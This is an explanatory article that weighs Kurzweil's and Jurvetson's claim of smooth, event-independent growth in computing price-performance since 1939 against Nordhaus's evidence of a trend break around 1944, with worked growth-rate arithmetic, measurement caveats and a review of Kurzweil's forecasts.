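# Eighty years of exponential growth in computing, and whether wars or pandemics have interrupted it

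## What is being measured, and what would count as an interruption

Since 1939, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by a factor commonly estimated in the tens of quadrillions (a quadrillion is a one followed by fifteen zeros). The same decades brought the Second World War, the Cold War, several recessions and the Covid-19 pandemic. People disagree about whether any of these events interrupted the growth, and the answer matters to anyone who projects it into the future, including people who use it to forecast artificial intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, said at a Transcendent Man live event that the curve had continued smoothly "through war and peace". *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), found a sharp break around the Second World War. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of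 it arises because people measure different things and mean different things by "interrupted".

### Five measures of computing power

People use "computing power" for at least five quantities.

One measure is the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. This number is the subject of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, up to the point where defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. He estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He noted that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according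 to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, which credits Carver Mead with naming the law. Nordhaus gives 18 months for the same revision, and both figures still circulate, but the museum quotes Moore's own words for two years. Strictly, the law covers the number of components on a chip, although people often stretch it to cover the speed of computers.

The speed of the fastest machine is a separate measure. TOP500, a project that has ranked supercomputers since 1993, times each machine on a standard linear algebra problem. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen, first at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations per second. El Capitan, at a US government laboratory, came second at 1.809 exaflops. The ranking covers only machines whose owners submit them, and most cloud companies don't. The Express Tribune (2026) cites a study by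 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues which found that Colossus, a system built by the AI company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan.

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Most of the argument about wars and pandemics concerns this quantity. It depends on markets as well as engineering, so a shortage that raises prices can lower it even if no machine becomes slower.

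Calculations per unit of energy can fall while speed rises. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists LineShine's power draw as 42.22 megawatts and El Capitan's as 29.69. Dividing speed by power gives about 52 billion calculations per joule for LineShine and 61 billion for El Capitan. When LineShine took first place, the speed record rose by about a fifth, while the record holder's energy efficiency fell by about 15 percent.

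Total installed capacity is the combined computing power of all the machines in use. For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI calculates this by converting each chip into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, according to its peak rate of 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents. This measure depends on spending as much as on technology, because buyers who double their budgets add twice as many chips even if the chips haven't improved.

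Each of the five can stall while another grows, as happened with two of them in November 2026. TOP500 (2026) found the ten leading supercomputers unchanged since June and only 27 new systems on the list, the fewest ever. In the same week, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 attributes the stall in its list to AI data centres taking the chips and memory, not to a slowdown in the technology itself.

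Transistor counts are an unreliable guide to performance. Until about 2004, shrinking a transistor also cut the power it needed, so designers could pack in more of them without more heat. When that relationship failed, clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) stalled, but transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the time a chip needs to finish a single task improved more slowly from around 2005, but the number of tasks it can finish in a given time kept growing at its old pace until around 2015. Nordhaus found that performance grew faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001, while Coyle and Hampton found that it grew more slowly throughout 1998 to 2023.

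### Exponential growth and the logarithmic chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. On an ordinary chart, such a series looks nearly flat for most of its length and rises steeply at the end, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 10 million. On this chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line, faster growth is a steeper line, and a change in the growth rate is a bend.

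In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) charted computing power per $1,000 since 1900, and the curve bends upward. According to the caption, computing power per $1,000 rose a thousandfold every 20 years at first, and later every 10. A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings, so the doubling time fell from about two years to about one.

Four formulas cover the conversions that come up in this literature. For a quantity that grows by a factor F over T years:

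- number of doublings = log₂ F
- doubling time = T ÷ log₂ F
- logarithmic growth rate, g = ln F ÷ T
- ordinary yearly growth = e^g − 1

Kurzweil, for example, claims that price-performance has improved by a factor of 75 quadrillion since 1939, a span of about 85 years. The base-2 logarithm of 75 quadrillion is 56, which means 56 doublings, or one every 1.5 years. Dividing the natural logarithm, 38.9, by 85 years gives a logarithmic growth rate of 0.457 a year. Raising e to that power gives 1.58, or growth of 58 percent a year.

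These averages change little even if the estimated total gain is far off. If the true gain were ten times smaller, the doubling time would be 1.6 years and the yearly growth 54 percent. But the averages can't be used to find interruptions, because they depend only on the two endpoints. A decade without growth followed by a decade of catching up would leave them unchanged.

Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, on which a doubling each year counts as 0.693, or 69.3 percent, rather than the usual 100 percent. The difference is trivial at 2 percent a year but large at the rates found in computing. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* puts the growth in transistor counts, from 2,300 on the first logic chip in 1971 to 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000, at 34 percent per year. That is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to 40 percent in ordinary terms, with a doubling time of just over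 two years.

### Comparing machines eighty years apart

No program runs on both a 1939 desk calculator and a current processor, so measuring growth over the whole period requires linking several measures of speed. Nordhaus set at one the speed of a person who, with pencil and paper, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For early calculators he used addition time, and treated multiplication as repeated addition if the machine could multiply no other way. For computers from the 1940s to about 1975 he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated against the performance of real machines. Engineers later counted millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and modern tests time whole programs. The best known are from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC).

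Researchers can link an old test to a new one through computers that were measured on both. If one computer scores 50 on the old test and 2 on the new one, each point on the new test is worth 25 on the old, and a later computer that scores 10 on the new test gets 250 on the old scale. Coyle and Hampton linked three editions of the SPEC tests in this way.

Small errors could accumulate over many such links, so Nordhaus checked the chain against a direct measurement. His colleague Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took 60 and 315 seconds respectively. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation according to a formula by Moravec that weighs additions against multiplications. The chained index had put it at 410 billion. The two figures are close for such a large increase, although the check covers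 only arithmetic.

To turn speed into price-performance, Nordhaus estimated what each machine cost to use. He spread its price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, added running costs, and removed general inflation with the price index for gross domestic product (GDP). The measured growth rate also depends on the unit of speed. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, using a single collection of computer prices, found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar but every 7.7 years in floating-point operations per dollar. Those are doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years.

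The data are weakest at the start of the record, which makes any claim about the Second World War harder to support. Nordhaus and an assistant gathered material on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Estimates of an early machine's performance differed by up to a factor of three. Nordhaus estimated that the best pre-war machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation, while Moravec estimated that mechanical calculators had brought a thousandfold gain by 1940.

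Statistical agencies instead use hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a computer (speed, memory, disk) contributes to its price. They then calculate what a fixed bundle of features would have cost in each year. A post on the blog The Shape of Code, *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, compares the two methods. Measuring the cost of a basic operation works for every kind of machine but leaves out storage and input and output, which made up most of the cost of some systems. Hedonic methods can include those, but they need detailed data and a separate model for each family of computers.

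Between 1969 and 2004 the official US price index for computers fell by 23 percent a year relative to general prices, while Nordhaus's index fell by 50 to 58 percent a year, depending on the period. One reason for the gap is that a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005, for example, a Dell that cost $809 contained an Intel chip priced at $218. Nordhaus's method is better suited to a claim about calculations per dollar.

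Finally, someone has to choose which machines to chart. A record series includes only machines better than every earlier one, so it can flatten but never fall. If the best new machine scores 100 in one year, 80 in the next and 150 in the third, the record series runs 100, 100, 150, and the bad year looks like a pause. The median machine's score might have gone from 40 to 25 to 45. In wartime, a single government-funded machine could set a record in a year when ordinary offices could not buy a calculator. The record can also stay flat while other machines improve. In the November 2026 ranking, the top score did not change, but Tom's Hardware reports that the speed needed to enter the list had risen by 7.3 percent since June, and the speed of the fiftieth machine by 12 percent.

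### Three kinds of interruption

The table shows a quantity that doubles every year, and three ways the series might continue if something goes wrong after year 2.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Temporary deviation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Level shift | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
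| Trend break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 | 22.6 |

In a temporary deviation, growth falls behind and later makes up the whole loss, so the line on a logarithmic chart dips and then returns to its old path. In a level shift, growth resumes at its old rate but from a lower starting point, so the line runs parallel to its old path and every later milestone arrives one year late. In a trend break, the growth rate changes. Here the doubling time lengthens from one year to two, so the line bends and the delay keeps growing, reaching two and a half years by year 7. All three changes can also be upward, as when wartime spending funds machines that peacetime buyers would not have ordered for years.

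The meaning of "the trend was not interrupted" therefore depends on which kind of interruption it rules out. If it rules out temporary deviations, growth must have stayed on the trend line every year, and one bad year refutes the claim even if the next year makes up the loss. If it rules out level shifts, computing must never have fallen permanently below its earlier trend, which can be checked only by estimating where that trend would have led. If it rules out only a trend break, the slope must have been the same before and after, which could be true even if a war set computing back ten years.

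Telling the three apart also takes time. In year 4 of the table, all three disturbed series are at 8, so an observer that year could not know which one she was living through.

The long charts show trend breaks much more clearly than level shifts. A chart that covers a 75-quadrillion-fold gain spans about 17 powers of ten. At 58 percent growth a year, losing one year of progress lowers the line by a fifth of a power of ten, or about two millimetres on a chart 20 centimetres tall. Estimates of early machines disagree by a factor of three, which equals about 2.4 years of growth at that pace. If a war had permanently set computing back two years, the loss would be within the measurement error for the machines built before and after it.

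## The view that the trend is smooth and indifferent to world events

Ray Kurzweil and Steve Jurvetson, an American venture capitalist, are the best-known advocates of the view that computing grows at its own pace regardless of world events. The claim rests on a chart that Kurzweil drew and Jurvetson has extended several times. In a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), Jurvetson called the chart the most important graph in the technology business.

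### Versions of the chart

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described a chart from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought after inflation. To his surprise, the points on the logarithmic chart curved upwards instead of forming a straight line. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and by 2001 was doubling every year. He called this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

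Kurzweil published a later version of his chart in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Its source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's computer data, printed histories, a 1961 work on the US Army Ordnance Corps' computers and several online timelines. Because Kurzweil's chart and Moravec's share data, their agreement is not independent evidence.

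In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil started the line in 1939, with the first programmable computers, so that the machines would be easier to compare. This version is a record series in 2023 dollars. He now describes the line as straight, and in Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, he said growth had been the same every year for 80 years. These claims are hard to reconcile with his 2001 essay, in which the pace rose by half around 1950 and had doubled again by the end of the century. The change around 1950 is within a few years of the break that Nordhaus dates to about 1944.

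The latest version of Jurvetson's chart, on steve.blog, covers 128 years and a 10²¹-fold gain. Kurzweil's figures give a gain of roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ since 1939. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a gain of about 14,000-fold for the four decades before 1939, or a doubling roughly every three years. This is only a rough check because the two men don't use identical data, but the result agrees with the early pace that Kurzweil reported in 2001. The point at the top right of Jurvetson's chart is a performance forecast for a 2026 chip from the company Mythic.

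### Which events the two men name

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that growth over the past century "was not affected by any of the things that happened", naming the Great Depression, both world wars and the Cold War. He gave the journalist Michal Lev-Ram the same list in 2017 and said that these events had "no effect on these very smooth trajectories" (Lev-Ram, 2017, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*). In another interview that autumn, he called the Second World War "a pretty big blip" but said it had left the trends untouched (Thompson, 2017, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*). He told Bessemer that he had once thought growth might speed up in wartime, but that wars did not change the rate. At a conference in Barcelona in March 2025, he again said that growth continued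 in both war and peace, according to the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil*.

In his 2009 talk, Jurvetson listed the Great Depression, "all the recessions" and both world wars, and saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy". On steve.blog he writes that the pace of innovation is "exogenous to the economy", meaning that causes outside the economy set it. The same passage, with the same events, appears in two steve.blog posts, *Moore evermore in computer history happy 50th birthday to the law* (2015) and *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023). The 2023 list does not include the Covid-19 pandemic.

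These statements are about wars, depressions and recessions, and neither man names a pandemic in any of them. Kurzweil does mention Covid-19 in his 2024 and 2025 talks, but as an example of how quickly computers helped Moderna design a vaccine. The claim that the trend also ran undisturbed through pandemics goes beyond what either man is recorded as saying.

Jurvetson's claim is also weaker than Kurzweil's. He accepts that sales, profits and the fortunes of individual companies may swing wildly, and says only that wars and slumps make no "meaningful change in the long-term trajectory". A temporary deviation or a small level shift would be compatible with his claim, but not with Kurzweil's "no effect".

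### Why growth might not depend on events

Kurzweil calls his explanation the law of accelerating returns. It starts with feedback: engineers use existing computers to design the next ones, so each advance makes the following one easier. In his 2001 essay he put this into equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. In the simplest version of the model:

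- V = a × W
- yearly gain in W = b × V

Here a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a yearly gain in W of ab × W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth, and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing:

- yearly gain in W = b × N × V

The growth rate is now ab × N. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is the double exponential curve. (The essay's final formula, as printed, contains a slip: it simplifies to an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower. Solving the equations does give the curve Kurzweil describes.)

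In Kurzweil's model, growth in computing depends on the economy, because spending is one of the variables. If a war or slump stopped all spending for two years, knowledge would stand still for two years and then grow again from where it had stopped. Computing would never return to its earlier path, which makes this a level shift. Because the knowledge survives, the model gives a good reason to expect growth to resume after a shock, but not to continue during one.

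Jurvetson gave a partial answer during the recession of 2009, when he said that university laboratories were "booming" and that companies might find pent-up demand once they had new products to sell. If ideas accumulate in laboratories while sales are poor, products can catch up afterwards, and the slump causes only a temporary deviation from the trend. This argument holds as long as the laboratories keep their staff and funding, which is easier in a recession than in a war that calls up engineers and diverts materials.

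Kurzweil uses S-curves to explain how growth continues when a technology stops improving, which feedback alone doesn't explain. In his account, each hardware generation improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and finally levels off as engineers approach the technology's physical limits. His clearest example is the vacuum tube, which engineers shrank year after year until they could make it no smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then the transistor was available and had much room for improvement. When a new generation takes over as the old one levels off, the S-curves join into a line that keeps rising. Kurzweil counts five generations (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), and so four transitions.

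Four handovers are a small sample, and the S-curve argument does not guarantee that a successor will be ready in time. If vacuum tubes had reached their limit ten years before anyone could make a good transistor, the line would have been flat for ten years. The handover that Kurzweil predicted next has not happened on his timetable. In 2001 he expected shrinking transistors to reach their limit by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The newest machines that he and Jurvetson cite from Google and Nvidia still use integrated circuits, although the design of the chips has changed. Jurvetson shows the lead passing from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, and then to custom chips for neural networks.

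The number of people trying to build better computers also supports this view. Kurzweil told Partisan Review (2000) that the smooth curve resulted from "thousands of different innovators" working on many different problems. His examples include a German relay computer, a British code-breaking machine and an American census machine. Rivalry helps sustain the trend because when one competitor fails, another can set the next record. By Jurvetson's account, Intel lost the lead to Nvidia about 15 years ago. Intel's chips since then all lie below his trend line, but the chart does not reveal that the company fell behind.

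If ten teams are trying to beat the current record and each has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Rivalry therefore protects well against a bankruptcy or a bad design. It protects less well against a world war or a shortage of some essential material, because these can stop many teams at once, and if one shock stops all ten, they are no safer than a single team. Most of the events in Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's lists are shared shocks of this kind.

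Someone might object that the growth was smooth because the industry planned it. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who thought Moore's law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil and Jurvetson both reply that the growth began long before anyone had a plan to follow, and Jurvetson points out that nobody who built a machine on the chart before 1965 knew there was a curve. This is a good answer, since companies cannot coordinate on a target that nobody has stated. But it relies on the early decades, where the data are weakest, and on machines that people selected afterwards with the curve already in mind.

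### Checking the totals

Kurzweil measures the gain by comparing the first and last machines on his chart. The first is the Z2, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in 1939. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil says it performed 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar. At that price, a machine doing one calculation per second would have cost about $143,000 in today's money. The last is a recent Nvidia chip, at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. Dividing half a trillion by 0.000007 gives 71 quadrillion, which is consistent with Kurzweil's figure of 75 quadrillion given how heavily he rounds.

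Several published versions of these numbers contain errors, and software produced some of the transcripts. The Barcelona transcript has computing going from 0.00007 to 0.00005 calculations per second per dollar, which would be a decline. Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) again gives 0.000007 as the starting value but puts the last machine at 135 billion, a gain of only 19 quadrillion, not the 75 quadrillion that Kurzweil claims in his next sentence. The starting value of 0.000007 is almost certainly right, because it appears in three of the four transcripts and is the only one that fits both of his totals. With 0.00007, the total for the Nvidia chip would be 7 quadrillion.

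In the Bessemer interview, Kurzweil had put the total at 20 quadrillion. His last machine at that time was a Google chip at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, which gives 19 quadrillion. Replacing it with the Nvidia chip multiplied the total by almost four, although nothing about the preceding 80 years had changed. A gain of that size takes about three years at the long-run growth rate of 58 percent a year, but Kurzweil was quoting the higher total by June 2024, within months of the lower one.

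The jump shows how much the total depends on the choice of a single machine, but the average doubling time since 1939 stays close to a year and a half with either chip. The first and last machines also may not do the same kind of work. Jurvetson notes that makers now optimise AI chips for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses much less precise numbers than most earlier computing did, so part of the recent gain comes from doing simpler calculations.

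### How long a stoppage the chart could reveal

On a logarithmic chart where the trend is a straight line from corner to corner, a complete two-year stop in an 85-year record would take up 2.4 percent of the chart's width, and so would lower the later part of the line by 2.4 percent of the chart's height. That is a factor of about 2.5 in computing power. Estimates of a single early machine's performance differ by a factor of three, and the Google and Nvidia chips differ by almost four, so a reader could not distinguish such a stop from the ordinary scatter between machines of about the same date.

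The world wars would be even harder to see, because computing was growing more slowly at the time. If it doubled every three years, as Kurzweil found for 1910 to 1950, a two-year stop would have set it back by a factor of only 1.6. A complete stop for the six years from 1939 to 1945 would have set it back by a factor of four, or 3.6 percent of the chart's height.

The number and choice of machines add to the difficulty. Forty-nine machines in a century is an average of one every two years, so a two-year gap between points is normal. Because the later chart includes only record holders, it can never show a fall in a bad year. It also starts in 1939, so it has no pre-war trend to compare with the post-war one. Claims about the First World War and the Great Depression therefore depend on the older chart, whose calculating machines are much less comparable.

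The chart is better evidence against long stoppages than against short ones. At the average growth rate since 1939, a ten-year stop would leave later values nearly 100 times lower than they would otherwise have been, a difference equal to 12 percent of the chart's height. A gap that large would probably be visible despite the scatter, and nobody has pointed to one.

Defenders of the smooth trend can reply that a stop too small to see in the record is also too small to matter over decades. A two-year stop delays everything after it by two years, which is little in a record of 85 years. Small errors in the estimated growth rate matter more. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a forecast that assumes 16 months will be too high by a factor of 3.2 after 20 years, while a forecast that misses a two-year stop will be too high by a factor of 2.5.

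I find no fault with this reply as a defence of Jurvetson's wording, and it is sound advice for anyone looking several decades ahead.

It doesn't support Kurzweil's stronger claim that wars had no effect, because a loss of several years would look the same on the chart as no effect. It is also less useful for short forecasts, since a two-year stop would take up 40 percent of a five-year forecast.

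### Kurzweil's projections and his later data

Kurzweil's forecasts show how much the growth rate matters. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares his 2005 book with the data in his 2024 book. In 2005 he projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. The Google chip's 130 billion calculations per second per dollar comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, 77 times less. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap to a factor of about 50. In his 2009 interview with the Computer History Museum, Kurzweil expected conventional silicon to reach 10¹⁶ by 2019 and called the hardware side of his forecast "pretty non-controversial".

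Kurzweil expected growth in computing to keep accelerating, and it didn't. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines in 2001 implies a doubling time of 2.5 years in 1939, 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. It gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but his 2024 book reports an actual gain of 11,200-fold, or one doubling every 16 months. That is still very fast exponential growth, but not the double exponential growth of his theory, and no war or pandemic is needed to explain the difference.

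The shortfall built up over time. A comment under Jurvetson's post on steve.blog places a 2016 Nvidia graphics card, with 11 trillion operations per second for $1,200, "perfectly on the line". The card was already below the value that Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives for that year, by a factor of about seven. The factor is about 80 for the 2023 Google chip and about 46 for the later Nvidia chip, if it counts as a 2024 machine. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would reduce each factor, but by less than half.

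Kurzweil's projected values from 2000 onwards already assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The cheaper arithmetic on AI chips is therefore no reason to discount his missed forecast.

If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2031, some 12 years later than Kurzweil predicted in 2009. By 2045 it would buy about 10¹⁹, whereas in 2005 he projected 10²⁶ for the mid-2040s. Letters from Prometheus also gives 10¹⁹ as the upper limit for 2045, but calls 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ much more likely. That lower range seems too pessimistic, because it would mean no more than four or five doublings in two decades, starting from the Nvidia chip, which is slower than the growth Kurzweil found for 1910 to 1950.

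## The view that growth began with a break in the 1940s and has been uneven since

Kurzweil's figures imply that price-performance has doubled about every year and a half since 1939. Nordhaus found almost the same average rate for 1945 to 2006, 45 percent a year on the logarithmic scale. They disagree about how the growth was spread over time. In Kurzweil's theory, the growth rate rises gradually for more than a century. Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade and found almost no growth before the mid-1940s, very fast growth afterwards, and large differences between the later decades.

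### A separate rate for each decade

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. On his index, a person with pencil and paper does one computation per second, so a million computations take 278 hours. He puts the cost of that work at $458 in 2006 dollars. By 2006, a computer could do it for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹.

He then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, using 235 observations, and let the line bend in 1945 and every ten years after that:

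- ln(cost) = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + …

Each "years since" term is zero before its date, so its coefficient measures how much the slope changes at that date. The slope in any decade is the sum of the coefficients up to then. The slope was −0.006 before 1945 and changed by −0.445 that year, so it was −0.451 for the following decade, or a fall in cost of 45.1 percent a year. The table gives Nordhaus's logarithmic rates, with doubling times calculated from them.

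| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time of price-performance | Change in the rate (points) | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | | |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | +44.5 | 6.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | −2.6 | 10.8 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | −6.2 | 9.8 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | −14.7 | 7.8 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | +52.7 | 8.3 |
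| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | −13.5 | 11.4 |

Even in the slowest post-war decade, computing improved quickly by the standards of other goods. Relative to wages, electricity became cheaper by 6 percent a year in the half-century after its introduction, while computing power became cheaper by 47 percent a year in the six decades after the war.

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Statisticians usually treat a change as real if it is at least about twice its standard error, and these two are more than six times theirs. The slowdown of 1975 is just under twice its standard error, and the other three changes could easily be chance. The pre-war growth rate is indistinguishable from zero. Its standard error is one percentage point, so the rate could lie anywhere between a decline of 1.4 percent a year and growth of 2.6 percent. All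 these margins assume that chance deviations die out quickly, and they would be wider if shocks to computing last.

The segments of the fitted line have to join, so its slope can change but its level cannot jump. If electronic machines had brought only a single sudden gain in 1946, the regression would have spread that gain over the decade, making it look like fast growth. But costs kept falling by about 40 percent a year until 1975, long after a one-time gain would have ended. The trend therefore did break in the 1940s, although part of the first decade's improvement may have been a jump in level.

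Nordhaus also compared the median machines of successive periods. By this method, the cost of computing fell by 1 percent a year between the late nineteenth century and the period 1900 to 1939, by 5 percent a year from then to the 1940s, and by 39 percent a year from the 1940s to the 1950s. His table of medians appears to contain a misprint. It lists the cost of a million computations as $25.70 in the 1940s and $76.40 in the 1950s, but the growth rates he calculated on either side of the 1950s both imply a cost of about $0.76 for that decade.

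### Dating the break to 1944

The regression by decades assumes that the line bends in 1945. To find the most likely year, Nordhaus used a Chow test, which compares the fit of a single line through all the data with that of separate lines for machines before and after a chosen year. If two lines fit much better than one, the growth rate probably changed. The year with the best fit was 1944, but neighbouring years fit almost as well, so the exact year is uncertain. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier draft with 187 devices, Nordhaus had put the break at 1940.

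The draft's list of individual machines helps explain why the date is so uncertain. The table compares the inflation-adjusted cost of computing on some of them with the cost of hand calculation in 1890.

| Year | Machine | Technology | Times cheaper than by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Adding Tabulator | electromechanical | 18 |
| 1935 | Marchant Model M | mechanical | 1.8 |
| 1939 | Bell Labs Model I | relays | 0.9 |
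| 1941 | Zuse Z3 | relays | 12 |
| 1942 | Atanasoff-Berry Computer | vacuum tubes | 51 |
| 1943 | Colossus | vacuum tubes | 140 |
| 1944 | Harvard Mark I | relays | 1.1 |
| 1946 | ENIAC | vacuum tubes | 250 |
| 1949 | EDSAC | vacuum tubes | 1,400 |

The Harvard Mark I was barely cheaper to use than a clerk calculating by hand, while Colossus, a year older, was 140 times cheaper. Much of the gap came from using vacuum tubes instead of relays, since tubes switch faster because they have no metal contacts to move. Koomey (2011) puts the speed of the earlier relay devices at about a thousandth of ENIAC's. Costs varied so much between early machines that a break in the trend fits the data almost equally well at several dates.

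No machine on the same list beat the Adding Tabulator of 1907 until the Atanasoff-Berry Computer of 1942, so a series showing only the records would have been flat for 35 years. Over the next seven years the record improved 27-fold, doubling about every 18 months.

### Whether the measurements could have created the break

The evidence is thinnest before the break, when Nordhaus trusted the data for only 12 technologies. In an earlier draft of *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he had verified 10 of the 18 machines from before 1943. The post-war data are far richer. One of his sources, Kenneth Knight, recorded the speed of 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963 and how many seconds of rental time a dollar bought, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016).

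Errors in the early data could hide some pre-war growth, but probably not enough to remove the break. Estimates for early machines have differed by a factor of three. If the figures for 1900 were three times too high and those for 1940 three times too low, the true gain would be nine times the measured one, adding 5.5 percentage points to annual growth over those 40 years. Price-performance would still have doubled only every 11 years or so, about seven times more slowly than after 1945.

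A more awkward problem is that Nordhaus switched from addition time to broader formulas in about 1944, when the break appears. His second large acceleration, in 1985, also comes just after his index starts using a test program called Dhrystone in 1984. An error in linking the old and new measures could look like a sudden improvement.

Such an error would affect only one decade, however. If the link in 1944 made the new machines look three times better than they were, it would add 11 percentage points to the yearly rate for 1945 to 1955. Nordhaus also found that addition time alone improved at nearly the same pace as his index between 1900 and 1978. Clock speed, which can be measured without a test program, follows a similar pattern. The median machine's clock speed rose by 44 percent a year between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, by only 4 percent a year between the 1970s and the 1980s, and by 30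 percent a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. Few pre-war machines had a clock, so these figures support the acceleration of the 1980s more strongly than that of the 1940s.

Smaller differences between decades are less certain. Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a set of tests published by the magazine PC World. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 62 percent a year on his index and 52 percent on WorldBench. On 30 computers tested over 11 months, WorldBench showed growth of 24 percent a year and a rival test, SYSmark98, showed 38 percent. He never learned why they differed. An uncertainty of ten percentage points or more is too small to explain the accelerations of 1945 and 1985, but it is larger than the difference between the first three post-war decades.

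### What Gray and Moravec found

Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, divided the record into three periods in *What Next?* (1999), the text of his Turing Award lecture. According to Gray, price-performance doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. He associates the first period with machines built before transistors, the second with separate electronic components, and the third with chips that hold very many transistors.

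Gray's totals match those of Nordhaus, even though the war falls in the middle of Gray's slow period, which seems to contradict a break in 1944. Over 70 years, Gray's doubling every seven years gives a 1,024-fold gain, and Nordhaus's rates give a gain of about 1,060-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. Gray's single rate averages 55 years of near-stagnation and 15 years of rapid growth, so it describes neither period. For 1955 to 1985, Nordhaus's rates imply a doubling every 2.1 years, close to Gray's 2.3.

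Hans Moravec's account of the war years is closer to Nordhaus's. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) says the pace quickened during the war, when electronic computers appeared. He puts the gain between 1940 and 1980 at a millionfold, close to the roughly 730,000-fold gain that Nordhaus's rates give for the same period. The two disagree about the years before the war. Moravec estimates a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, or a doubling every four years, while Nordhaus puts the improvement from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold.

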